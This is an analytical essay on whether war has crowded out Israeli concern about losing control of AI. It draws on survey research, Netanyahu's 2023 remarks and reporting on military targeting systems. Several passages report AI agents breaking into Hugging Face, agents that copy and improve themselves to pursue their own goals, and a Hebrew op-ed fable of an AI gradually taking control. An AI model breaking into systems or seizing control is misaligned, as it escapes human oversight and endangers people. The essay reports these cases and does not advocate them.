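People may respond differently to an enemy than to a pandemic. The largest study of the Russian invasion of Ukraine, *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025), found no sign that the invasion reduced worry about climate change. It compared surveys of 27,000 people in the European Union from January 2022, just before the invasion, and from the following autumn. Worry rose in 19 of the 27 member states and stayed the same in the other eight. The summer between the surveys was exceptionally hot, which could have raised worry and hidden a small effect of the war. The rise was also slightly smaller in countries close to the fighting, as one would expect if nearby danger used up some worry.

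Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, compared answers from nearly 8,000 people in five EU countries in 2024 with answers from 2020. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made people significantly more concerned about economic and physical insecurity, but their underlying concern about climate change had hardly changed.

For *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures* (2023), Rinscheid and Koos randomly assigned 5,438 Germans in April 2022 to imagine a worsening war, a worsening pandemic, both or neither. They then asked how willing participants were to bear costs or give up freedoms to limit climate change. The war scenario made no significant difference to either, and the pandemic scenario raised willingness slightly, by 0.13 and 0.15 points on seven-point scales. These results have limited relevance to Israel because the war scenario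 was about energy supplies and prices, not attacks on Germany, and even participants who imagined neither crisis were living through the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Ukrainians themselves are a closer match to Israelis. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* found that people critically affected by the war were significantly more likely to report high concern about climate change than those it had affected relatively little. The paper's preferred explanation is that one threat makes people more sensitive to others. But everyone in the comparison was at war, and those who suffered most may have differed beforehand or seen the fighting ruin land and water around them.

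The evidence is mixed. An Ipsos survey of 50 countries, described in Sustainability Magazine's *Ipsos*, found lower worry about climate change, which the magazine attributes to war and inflation. But the survey also found the highest concern in South Korea, which has lived with a hostile neighbour for decades. In Israel, Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman (2024), in *Does Climate Change Worry Decrease during Armed Conflicts?*, surveyed the same 202 adults before and during an armed conflict. Following the same people is the right design, but the sample is small and there is no comparison group outside the war, so the study cannot settle the question either way.

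On balance, attention to climate change falls in a crisis, but worry about it usually holds up. This may not carry over to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession, whereas few Israelis are likely to have had a settled worry about losing control of AI when the war began. Someone who has never followed the argument for that worry must pay some attention to it before worrying at all, so a shortage of attention could stop concern from forming even if it cannot remove concern that already exists. The climate studies don't rule this out. One piece of evidence against it is that in early 2025, well into the war, Israelis told Pew that they had heard about as much about AI as people elsewhere, although Pew did not ask what they had heard.

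### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of warnings about extinction from AI say the warnings divert people from bias, misinformation and job losses. This is the reverse of the effect proposed for Israel, where war would divert people from existential AI risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

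The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), but the third experiment did not reproduce this. In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

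Hoes and Gilardi varied how much people read about a remote danger and measured their concern about closer ones. The argument about Israel is that a close danger reduces concern about a remote one. Their result can't simply be reversed to support this, because a siren interrupts thoughts about superhuman AI more reliably than an article about superhuman AI distracts people from a siren. Five headlines are also far less exposure than three years of war. And because both kinds of danger in the experiments came from the same technology, reading about one could easily have reminded people of the other. One group did read only about present harms, but the article's regressions estimate the effects of the extinction headlines. A direct test would show some Israelis news about the war and others something neutral, then ask everyone how concerned they are about losing control of AI.

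### Rating and ranking in the Israeli surveys

In May 2026, 49% of JPPI's respondents rated global warming a significant threat to humanity, but in July only 5% of INSS's respondents put it among Israel's three main threats for the next five years. Differences between the surveys, rather than crowding out, explain this 44-point gap. Some of it arises because INSS's respondents had to choose between threats, and the rest because the two institutes asked about different things.

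Asking about a threat to the country rather than to humanity seems, by itself, to make only a small difference. According to Hayadan's *Israelis downplay the severity of the climate crisis*, 42% of Israelis in a 25-country survey called climate change a serious threat to their country, the lowest share of any country surveyed. That is 7 points below JPPI's figure for the threat to humanity, though the pollsters and dates differ.

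The five-year limit matters more, and INSS's own ratings give a rough idea of how much. In them, 33% of respondents thought worsening effects likely and 35% expected high damage from them. Someone who sees a serious threat to Israel in that period would presumably hold both opinions. At most 33% can have held both, and about 12% would have if the two opinions were unrelated (0.33 × 0.35). They are probably related, so the true share is probably between those two figures.

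If it is 33%, the differences in wording, scope and time span account for 16 points of the 44-point gap, and having to choose accounts for the other 28. If it is 12%, the differences account for 37 points and having to choose accounts for 7. Having to choose therefore explains about a sixth to two-thirds of the gap.

American surveys make it plausible that a question's scope and time frame strongly affect which problem people name. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) compared two questions that each ask for a single problem. Very few Americans mention global warming or the environment when asked for the most important problem facing the country today, but a quarter did when asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted. Evensen and colleagues found a smaller shift when they asked whether climate change or COVID-19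 was the bigger threat. Climate change was chosen by 42% when the question was about the United Kingdom and by 55% when it was about the world.

Even ratings depend heavily on wording. Ben-Gurion University's *Broad public concern about climate change in Israel crosses political lines* reports that 77% of Israelis were concerned about climate change. The survey took place in June 2024, during the Gaza war, according to The Jerusalem Post. The share was 72% among right-wing voters, whereas only 21% of JPPI's right-wing respondents gave global warming a 4 or a 5. Opinion on the right may have changed in two years, but it is also much easier to say you are concerned about something than to call it a significant threat to humanity.

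INSS's ranking also gives a way to estimate how much concern about other threats would grow if the military ones disappeared. Each respondent chose three scenarios, so the percentages add up to 300. In July, the four military scenarios (a nuclear Iran, a large missile attack, a prolonged war and a war with a regional coalition) accounted for 114 of those 300 points. If these threats disappeared and people spread the freed choices over the other ten scenarios in the same proportions as before, climate change would rise from 5% to 8%, and violent conflict among Israelis from 39% to 63%. If AI had been on the list and had started as low as climate change, it too would have risen by only about three points, though people might choose differently in peacetime.

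### Extinction warnings in peaceful countries

War may also be unnecessary as an explanation if people everywhere are unmoved by extinction warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that they are, for three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic to them. And they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

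Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their evidence is mostly about what mobilises people. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. In an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control.

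So the low salience of AI is not peculiar to Israel. The psychological explanation is less well supported. The message test makes people choose between messages, so some theme has to come last, and the test cannot show why a particular theme did. If most people could not take in a warning of extinction, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines should have had no effect, but they had one. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an event that gave people something concrete to think about.

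The three barriers could account for low concern in any country, but they explain why Israelis would be less concerned than Americans only if war strengthens the barriers. It might, because people who already have daily reminders of death could be quicker to dismiss another one. War would then reduce concern about AI through defensiveness rather than a shortage of attention. But Trippenbach and colleagues also give a reason to expect the opposite. They attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly to many millions of people's personal memories of the devastation of the Second World War. By that reasoning, Israelis should find catastrophe easier to imagine than most people do.

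### What each cause predicts

Concern could fall during the fighting for reasons other than a shortage of attention or worry. Hayadan describes a study in which about a quarter of Israelis said they had changed their attitude to the importance of the environmental struggle after Greta Thunberg and other climate activists made pro-Palestinian statements. The war led to that change through anger at the activists. It is therefore more informative to consider together what happens when the fighting stops, whether other issues are affected too, and which Israelis are least concerned.

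If Israelis are unworried about AI because military AI is part of their national identity, concern should be lowest among those who identify most with the army. JPPI's finding that Jews are less concerned than Arabs fits this explanation, but the gap is 25 points for AI and 29 points for global warming, which is unrelated to the army. Ben-Gurion University has also found that religious affiliation explains Israelis' attitudes to the climate better than politics does. A gap between groups therefore supports the identity explanation only if it is larger for AI than for other dangers, or remains after controlling for religion and similar differences.

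Economic interest is hard to separate from identity, because a programmer who served in an intelligence unit has reasons of both kinds to think well of AI. Researchers could help separate the two by comparing people with similar military service, some of whom earn their living from technology and some of whom don't.

| Proposed cause | When fighting stops | Other issues | Who is least concerned about AI |
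|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce worry | Concern about AI rises | Concern about all non-security dangers falls during fighting | People most afraid of the war |
| Scarce attention | AI gets more coverage and more people name it as a priority, while ratings of existing concern barely change | Every non-security issue loses attention during fighting, except those the war aggravates, such as the cost of living | People whose lives the war disrupts most, if they had no opinion about AI before it |
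| Lasting shock of October 2023 | Little change at first | Other distant dangers also lose ground from October 2023 | People whom the attack affected most |
| Military AI as part of national identity | Little change | Concern about the climate and other non-military dangers is unaffected | Groups that identify most with the army |
| State policy of racing for power | Policy stays the same | Other strategic technologies get similar treatment | Officials and security experts, more than the public |
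| Economic interest in technology | No change | People also worry less about other technologies that pay their wages | People who work or invest in the technology sector |
| General psychological barriers | No change | Other remote or abstract catastrophes also rank low | No particular group, and people in peaceful countries are much the same |

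## What October 2023 changed

The wars could have displaced a debate about the dangers of AI only if Israelis were already having one. The best evidence that they were is a series of statements Netanyahu made in 2023, including a warning to the United Nations fifteen days before the Hamas attack. His warnings were fairly specific, but he gave them mostly to foreign audiences, and his government did little that matched them.

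### Netanyahu's warnings

In June 2023 Netanyahu spoke by telephone with Elon Musk and then with Sam Altman. JNS's *Netanyahu speaks with Musk, Altman, drafting national AI policy* reports that Musk talked about the need for governments to understand the dangers of AI as well as its opportunities, and about Israel's chance of becoming a significant player in the field. Netanyahu's public response was mostly about Israel's chance. He promised to make Israel a global AI power, as it already was in cyber security, and to convene policy teams "in the coming days". All Israel News quotes him that summer concluding from his conversations with Musk and Altman that there was "no opportunity of not entering AI with full force".

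Netanyahu said more about the dangers of AI on 18 September, when he visited Tesla in California and spoke publicly with Elon Musk. In the conversation, transcribed in Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism*, he called AI a blessing and a curse. He warned of manipulated minds, uncontrollable wars and machines that might come to control humans, as in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. He thought humanity had only a few years to adapt.

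Netanyahu also had a rough plan in which like-minded states would first agree on a code of conduct. Rival powers would then follow out of self-interest, because an exchange of AI attacks could escalate until everybody lost. He called this "mutually assured chaos", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. He thought rogue states, criminals and lone individuals were the hardest problem. Musk replied that a dangerously powerful system would need an enormous data centre, and that the heat from a 100-megawatt one is visible in infrared from space. Netanyahu compared this with tracing uranium enrichment plants and called it good news.

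Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Max Tegmark then joined them. Tegmark is an MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that promotes AI safety. In Rev's *AI Safety Panel*, he argues that if people passively wait for machines smarter than themselves, they will very likely go extinct, as the Neanderthals did when a smarter species arrived. Netanyahu, who had read Tegmark's book, asked him to explain the danger and then summarised it accurately, saying that machines far more intelligent than people might not value human existence and would "program us out".

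Netanyahu did not treat this as urgent. He hoped to have about six years before facing the book's largest questions, and spent more of the discussion on monopolies and unemployment. *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could 'cannibalize' more jobs than it creates* (Daniel, 2023) took its headline from his concern about jobs. When Tegmark proposed pausing the riskiest work, Netanyahu answered that a pause would not happen and that the only thing to do was to "accelerate our own efforts".

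Four days later he addressed the UN General Assembly. According to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a compilation of leaders' remarks on AI that week, he listed perils such as job losses and AI-driven wars. He said that perhaps an even greater threat was that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans", and he called on the leading nations to deal with these dangers quickly and together. JTA reports that he spent the last six minutes of his speech on AI, while Fox News says he spent the latter half on it.

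Two weeks before the attack, Israel's prime minister publicly described the loss of control over AI and asked for international rules against it. By then, he had also ruled out slowing down.

### How far the interest went beyond him

Many other leaders were talking about AI that week. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recalled that only two other leaders had used the term in 2017, whereas now it was "on everyone's lips". Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, spoke of frontier AI that might surpass humanity's collective intelligence and be impossible for people to understand. Netanyahu's interest seems to have come from Musk, as he told Musk that he had been thinking about controlling AI ever since they last discussed it.

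*Netanyahu*, Lazaroff's article in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the prime minister telling his ministers that he had been formulating a national AI plan for several months. The aim was for Israel to become the number three country in AI.

Israeli politics was also occupied with a dispute over the courts. Since early 2023 the government had been trying to reduce their power, and its opponents had protested for months, including outside Tesla during the visit. Musk said the interview had brought him more negative reactions from Tesla's employees than anything else he had done, and he asked Netanyahu to address the judicial reform. Netanyahu defended it at length, then said he would focus on it as soon as he got back to Israel. Minutes earlier he had called AI the most important development of their lifetimes. By his own account, then, the courts would have been his priority that autumn even if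 Hamas had not attacked.

Israeli officials were also working on AI, but on different dangers. The ministries of innovation and justice had drafted principles for regulating it, and in June 2023 the State Comptroller, who audits the government, began an inquiry into the country's preparations. The Comptroller's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the government for not having approved the principles. It calls for regulation to cover risks including discrimination, invasions of privacy and misuse that threatens security. Its summary does not discuss systems that escape human control.

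Britain's example suggests what Israel might have done in peacetime. Dowden also told the General Assembly that nobody could hold back the technology, but his government was preparing an international summit on AI safety, which took place that November. The compilation names Israel and Britain together as countries advocating serious global action. Netanyahu's proposal was smaller. At the end of the panel, he invited the participants to Israel, with some of their colleagues and a few other leaders, to discuss an international strategy for like-minded states. The war began 19 days later. If the war stopped anything relevant to loss of control, it was most likely this meeting, because it depended on Netanyahu's own time and on foreigners' willingness to travel. But he had made the offer on stage and set no date, so the meeting might never have happened anyway.

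### Planning before and after the attack

The attack changed what Netanyahu spoke about first. A year later, Netanyahu (2024) began *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN General Assembly* by saying that he had not intended to come, because his country was "at war, fighting for its life". This is weak evidence about AI, because he had left AI to the end of his speech in 2023 too. What happened to the state's AI plans is better evidence, because the plans have budgets and deadlines.

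Those plans were in trouble long before the war. Netanyahu commissioned one in 2018, and hundreds of experts volunteered on it for about two years. They proposed spending 10 billion shekels, but no authorised government forum ever discussed their recommendations. The Media Line's *Israel’s AI Sector Falling ‘Far, Far Behind’ Other Countries* attributes the lack of money to political instability, as Israel held five elections in four years. A second committee reported in December 2020, and the government funded about a fifth of what that committee recommended. The innovation minister launched a third plan in July 2022, but after the government changed at the end of that year, the plan remained "a dead letter", according to the state comptroller, quoted in Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for Israel's AI lag*.

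On the Tesla panel, Netanyahu promised a national policy within a few months. Given that history, the policy would probably have been late in peacetime too. The war could have caused, at most, the part of each later delay that came after the attack.

| Step | Planned | What happened | Time after 7 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of the national programme | Spend 550 million shekels between August 2021 and the end of 2023 | State bodies committed about 40% of the money | Under 3 of 29 months |
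| Second phase | Begin in 2023, after approval in February | The partner bodies signed their agreement in September 2024 | About 11 of 19 months |
| Netanyahu's national policy | Announce it "in a few months" from September 2023 | A committee first met in 2025, and the government approved policies in 2026 | Nearly all |

The war can explain little of the shortfall in the first phase. Of the 220 million shekels committed, 37 million came from an agreement for a Hebrew and Arabic language model. The Defence Ministry's research directorate signed it on 31 December 2023, nearly three months into the war. State bodies had committed at most a third of the budget before the attack, when about nine-tenths of the time had passed. The Israel Innovation Authority, which manages part of the programme, disputes the 40% figure, according to Globes. The defence directorate also failed to provide the infrastructure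 it had promised for training large models by the end of 2023. The war may have contributed to that failure, but the comptroller's summary does not attribute any of the delays to it.

The war could have had a larger effect on the second phase, but the partners had already gone nearly eight months without an agreement when the war began. They eventually signed while the fighting continued. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced the launch on 17 September, with a budget of 500 million shekels.

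International rankings also show that much of the decline came before the attack. In an Oxford index of how ready governments are for AI, Israel fell from 20th place in 2020 to 30th in 2023. On the part of the index that covers strategy and digital capability, it fell from 35th to 68th.

Eugene Kandel, who chairs the Israeli policy institute RISE Israel, told JNS that the country "arrived late" to the stage when other countries prepared for AI. JNS attributed this to years of political paralysis and war. Through the end of 2023, the comptroller's evidence points overwhelmingly to the paralysis. After that, the war probably mattered more, especially for Netanyahu's own policy, since a prime minister directing a war has less time to oversee anything else.

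### Opportunity as well as risk

Some Israelis complained during the war that it was drawing attention away from the importance of AI. In an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli businessman recalled a firefight in Lebanon in which his commander stood without shooting or taking cover so he could see whether more enemies were coming. He argued that Israel should likewise look beyond the fighting and not "miss the tectonic shifts" caused by AI. But he feared that Israel would be left behind. He wanted tens of billions of shekels in investment and a corporate tax rate of 5% for qualifying AI companies, instead of the usual 23%, and he compared the task to David Ben-Gurion's pursuit of nuclear capability in the 1950s.

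His complaint matters for the crowding-out argument because it concerns the benefits of AI. If war left the government too little time for plans that promised jobs and power, the same shortage of attention could by itself explain why it neglected a speculative danger during those months.

The shortage seems to have been largely confined to the state. About 8,300 technology workers, or about 2% of the sector's workforce, left the country for at least a year between October 2023 and July 2024, but investors remained interested. Israeli start-ups raised about $9.3 billion in the first half of 2025, 54% more than a year earlier, and JNS reports that AI companies took the largest share.

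By 2025 the government had also returned to AI. JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee* describes the first meeting of the Nagel Committee, which Netanyahu set up to find ways to accelerate AI development. In October he appointed a retired brigadier general from military intelligence as the country's first AI chief, and in 2026 the government approved a broad set of AI policies, according to The Jerusalem Post. The second Iran campaign came between the appointment and the approval.

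A shortage of attention can explain why the government put off AI, but it explains less well why only part of Netanyahu's earlier agenda returned. In September 2023 he had called for both faster development and international rules to keep machines under human control. The committee's task covered only development, although a government with enough time to appoint an AI committee could easily have asked it to consider loss of control too. The likelier reason for the difference is that development had businessmen, researchers and two earlier expert plans behind it, while the warning about control depended on Netanyahu and his American acquaintances.

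The comptroller notes that the war also drew attention to one AI danger, deepfakes, which various parties used for propaganda and disinformation. An Israeli official who began to worry about AI after October 2023 would therefore have had a more immediate reason than the possibility of machines taking control.

### Climate change as a parallel

At the same General Assembly in 2023, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that AI was not an immediate focus for many people because climate crises were taking up "all of the oxygen". In Israel, war and national security should have crowded out concern about climate change, among other issues, since the attack. Climate change is, like existential AI risk, a global danger that no army can defeat, but it already had an established movement behind it, which existential AI risk did not.

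Most Israelis in Ben-Gurion University's survey were still concerned about AI risk eight months into the war in Gaza. In INSS's surveys, few people put it among the three main threats, but the share hardly changed between the ones before and after the second Iran campaign. Both of those surveys date from more than two years after October 2023, so a large fall could have come earlier.

If concern about AI behaved like concern about climate change, the war would have done little to reduce whatever concern existed. The effect on AI concern may have been even smaller, because some Israelis turned against environmental campaigning when climate activists took the Palestinian side, and people who warn about extinction from AI have given Israelis no obvious reason of that kind to stop listening. But most Israelis had heard of climate change long before the attack, so the comparison cannot show whether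 the war prevented new concern about AI from forming.

### The warnings of September 2026

By September 2026 there was much more news about AI, and Israeli media reported it during an election campaign. *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026), published on the English site of the newspaper Israel Hayom, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week. Coxon had warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build technology that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

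The article clearly explains loss of control, describing AI agents that copy and improve themselves until they pursue their own goals, and a milder outcome in which people gradually hand over control until they can no longer decide their own future. Most of this comes from The Wall Street Journal, and the politics it covers are entirely American. Shulman covers a bill in Congress to require "kill switches" and the White House's request that companies submit models for testing, but says nothing about what Israel might do. The Times of Israel treated AFP's interview with Yoshua Bengio similarly. That article contrasts Donald Trump's dismissal of the warnings as "hoaxes" with greater openness in the European Union and Canada.

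Newspapers in a country without the leading laboratories naturally treat this as foreign news, but a government can still act when the laboratories are elsewhere. The same week, Canada and Germany jointly gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build a safer kind of AI. Neither country was at war, which fits the idea that countries at peace are freer to take on such projects, though Canada was also supporting one of its most famous scientists.

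Both articles were in English, and many of their readers live abroad. A Hebrew opinion piece on Ynet in October is better evidence of what Israeli voters could read. Its author, who studies decision-making at Reichman University, begins with Coxon's resignation and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He then imagines an AI system called Shlomo (the Hebrew form of Solomon) that has no consciousness and no wish for power.

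Tel Aviv's city council asks Shlomo to cut traffic congestion by 20%, and it does so by improving the timing of traffic lights. When asked to halve road accidents, it automatically limits the speed of cars, and when asked to eliminate them, it bans driving. To stop terrorism, it proposes collecting everyone's messages, locations and purchases, and warns that a version that respects privacy would be 40% less effective. People accept each proposal because the previous one worked. When asked how to prevent war, Shlomo recommends transferring control of weapons to a central body that serves no single nation. It finally identifies humanity as the last remaining problem, and people skim the slides and approve that solution too.

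The author considers a film-style machine rebellion unlikely. He argues that a machine can learn that control is useful without wanting it, and that people will stop checking a system that is usually right. Tegmark made a similar argument to Netanyahu in 2023, saying that companies and armies that hand decisions to machines will beat those that don't, so people may give up control voluntarily. This becomes loss of control in the strict sense only when people can no longer reverse what they have approved.

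The wars and the election did not keep the subject out of the Israeli press. An Israeli academic made an argument about human extinction on a major Hebrew news site in the month of a general election. But he used it to criticise human habits and did not ask the next government for anything.

### The election agenda

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israelis Reveal Their Main Considerations in Deciding Which Party to Vote for* (2026) gives the clearest picture of what voters had in mind. The survey ended on 3 September, just before Coxon's resignation, so it cannot show whether the warnings affected anyone. It did not offer AI as an answer, but it does show which issues AI would have had to outrank.

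Among Jews, 39% named foreign affairs and security as one of the top two influences on their vote, and 38% named the economy and the cost of living. With 605 Jewish respondents, that one-point difference is within the margin of error. Among Arabs, who received a slightly different list, 53.5% chose crime in Arab society and 46% chose the economy.

Security had a clear lead only on the Jewish right, where 47% named it. In the centre it came fourth, with 25%, behind the economy, conscription and the party's leader. On the left it came third, behind religion-and-state issues and the economy. Even without security in the campaign, centrist voters would have had several other subjects to consider before AI.

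The attack influenced the vote in other ways, though. Among Jews, 68% said the events of 7 October were a central factor in their choice of party, against 32% of Arabs. This fits crowding out, because Arabs are also much more likely than Jews to rate AI a significant threat. But in the same survey, only 8% of Arabs were optimistic about the future of national security, compared with 39% of Jews, which doesn't fit crowding out. If people have a limited capacity for worry, Arabs' greater pessimism about security should leave them less worried about AI than Jews, yet they are more worried. Perhaps the question about 7 October measured whom people blamed for the attack more than how much it still frightened them.

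AI received some attention during the campaign period. The new AI directorate presented its plans as the campaign began, and Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* criticises them as late and thin. Globes puts the construction of a supercomputer first among the main questions it says the directorate ignored. Criticism of that kind pushes a government to build faster.

### Division at home

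Internal division also competes strongly with war for Israelis' attention. In a December 2025 JPPI survey, 55% considered polarisation within society the country's greatest threat, the highest share JPPI had recorded. The Jerusalem Post reports that 23% chose the Iranian nuclear threat and 18% the conflict with the Palestinians. JPPI had an interest in the results because it used them to promote its own proposal for a short constitution, but INSS's later surveys also found fear of internal conflict near the top of Israelis' concerns.

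A domestic concern dominated the December survey, which took place six months after the first Iran campaign. This seriously weakens the claim that Israelis would worry more about AI in peacetime. In September 2026, 56% of Israelis told the Israel Democracy Institute that some people on the losing side were likely to respond to the election result with force. People who expect such violence have an urgent reason to think about something other than superhuman AI, whatever happens in Iran or Gaza.

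The objection holds only in part, because war causes some of the division. Israelis argue about who should be conscripted partly because the army needs more soldiers, and the demand for a state inquiry exists only because of the attack. Peace would gradually weaken those disputes, but it would have less effect on the dispute over the courts, which already occupied Netanyahu and his opponents before October 2023.

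### What a ceasefire could show

The most direct test would be whether concern about AI rises when the fighting stops. No published survey allows that comparison, because there are no ratings comparable to JPPI's from the ceasefire of May 2026 for the period before the attack or for a period of heavy fighting.

Repeating the question during the next lull would help, but AI has changed too much for a simple comparison. Suppose JPPI asked again in December 2026 and the share who saw a significant threat had risen from 38% to 50%. The ceasefire might be responsible, or the breach of Hugging Face, or the resignations in September. To separate these causes, a pollster would have to ask the same question at the same times in a country at peace and see whether concern had risen more in Israel than there. Even then, the comparison would only cover a lull, when reservists can still expect another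 call-up.

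## Military AI and national identity

Israelis might be unworried about AI for a reason that has little to do with scarce attention: they may see it as one of the things that keep them alive. The argument has four steps:

1. Israelis credit technology with their survival.
2. AI is now part of that technology.
3. People are slow to see a protector as a danger.
4. Warnings about losing control of AI therefore meet resistance in Israel.

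If this is right, peace would change little, because people don't stop being grateful to an army when a ceasefire begins. But the conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that gratitude for one kind of AI carries over to others. A missile interceptor has little in common with a general-purpose model built in California, and an Israeli could be grateful for the interceptor while fearing the model.

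### Trust in the army and its technology

JPPI found that 82% of Jewish Israelis trusted the army's senior command in March 2026, at the start of the second Iran campaign, and 75% still did in May. Only 41% of all Israelis trusted the government in May, so trust in the army does not reflect general confidence in the state. But the question was about commanders, and people who trust them may have no opinion about military software.

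No pollster appears to have asked Israelis how much they credit missile defence or military AI with their safety. The nearest evidence is what some AI specialists told Goldman (2023) in *AI community fractured over Israel-Hamas war*. Shira Eisenberg, an engineer who advises an Israeli association for AI ethics, pointed to Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets from Gaza and which she described as AI-powered. She said that ruling out AI in wartime would endanger many people. Yoav Goldberg, a professor at Bar-Ilan University, thought AI had probably helped to prevent attacks before October 2023. Both were answering a hostile open letter, so they had reason to stress the benefits. Goldberg also imagined a system that could have warned of the Hamas attack. No system prevented that attack, which gave Israelis reason to doubt that technology would protect them.

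The standing of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, is equally hard to measure. It is central to the army's work on AI, and its veterans' careers in technology companies probably add to its prestige. Even *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a very critical investigation by an Israeli journalist, calls the unit elite. But there seems to be no poll on public opinion of it, and the intelligence failure of October 2023 may have damaged its reputation.

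There is better evidence that Jewish Israelis are slow to see the army as a danger to others. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports a July 2025 survey by the Israel Democracy Institute in which 78% of Jews believed the army was making substantial efforts to avoid unnecessary suffering in Gaza, and 70% trusted its reports on Palestinian civilian casualties. People who hold these views are likely to doubt a report that army software marks innocent people to be killed.

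Israeli Jews can still be critical, though. In JPPI's May survey, 62% of Jews wanted a commission of inquiry into October 2023 as soon as possible, and about nine in ten said a soldier was wrong to smash a statue of Jesus in Lebanon.

People can also see a technology as both protective and dangerous. Foreign experts generally believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, yet 85% of Jews rated the spread of these weapons a significant threat to humanity. They were presumably thinking of an Iranian bomb. Israelis might come to fear an enemy's AI while trusting their own, but that fear would not make them worry about losing control of Israeli AI.

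### How Lavender and the Gospel work

Two systems dominate the debate about military AI in Israel. Lavender rates people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the Gospel proposes buildings as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024), an international campaign group, pieced together how they work from press reports, army publications, a 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander and a February 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI. The presentation described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Such a tool works roughly as follows:

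1. The army collects surveillance data on Gaza's residents.
2. Analysts give the program examples of people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. Everybody else has no label.
3. The program looks for traits that the examples share. Going by the commander's book, these could include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses.
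4. The program gives other residents a score according to how closely they match.
5. Officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target.

Computer scientists call this positive unlabelled learning. The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so the program cannot learn directly how a militant differs from a civilian who lives like one. For example, a man who has fled two bombed neighbourhoods may have changed his address and phone as often as a militant in hiding. The officers' choice of threshold matters as much as the program. If they lower it, the list grows and includes more people with weak or no links to militants.

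Another tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but warned that phone location data is too inaccurate to establish where a particular person is.

Less is known about the Gospel. It processes surveillance data to produce lists of structures, including military sites such as tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and what intelligence analysts called "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably learns from examples, as Lavender does. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that the system generates targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation.

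### The reporting and the army's reply

Abraham's investigation appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, on 3 April 2024. Six intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had relied on it almost entirely in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

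According to Ynetnews, intelligence staff had checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that it was right in 90% of cases, which led the army to approve its extensive use. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

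In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently, and commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against the military advantage.

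The denial is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The claim about independent checks is harder to judge. The army described its directives, while Abraham's sources described what officers did, so both accounts could be accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the army seems to have used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. It cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

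The army's reply also matters for the identity argument. It described its best-known AI system as a database, which it presumably would not have done if it wanted the public to credit AI with its survival. But it has been less modest about the Gospel, which it named in a 2023 article on its website, and officers have boasted about how quickly such tools produce targets.

Two later accounts go further than Abraham's original report. The Arabic outlet Noon Post relays a March 2025 Guardian article about a language model that Unit 8200 trained on large amounts of Palestinian text and speech. An analyst could reportedly ask it who in the Hebron area had spoken angrily about the army the week before. Noon Post's account is second-hand and the outlet is openly hostile to Israel, so its warning that such a model could lead to people being killed for their intentions should be read with caution.

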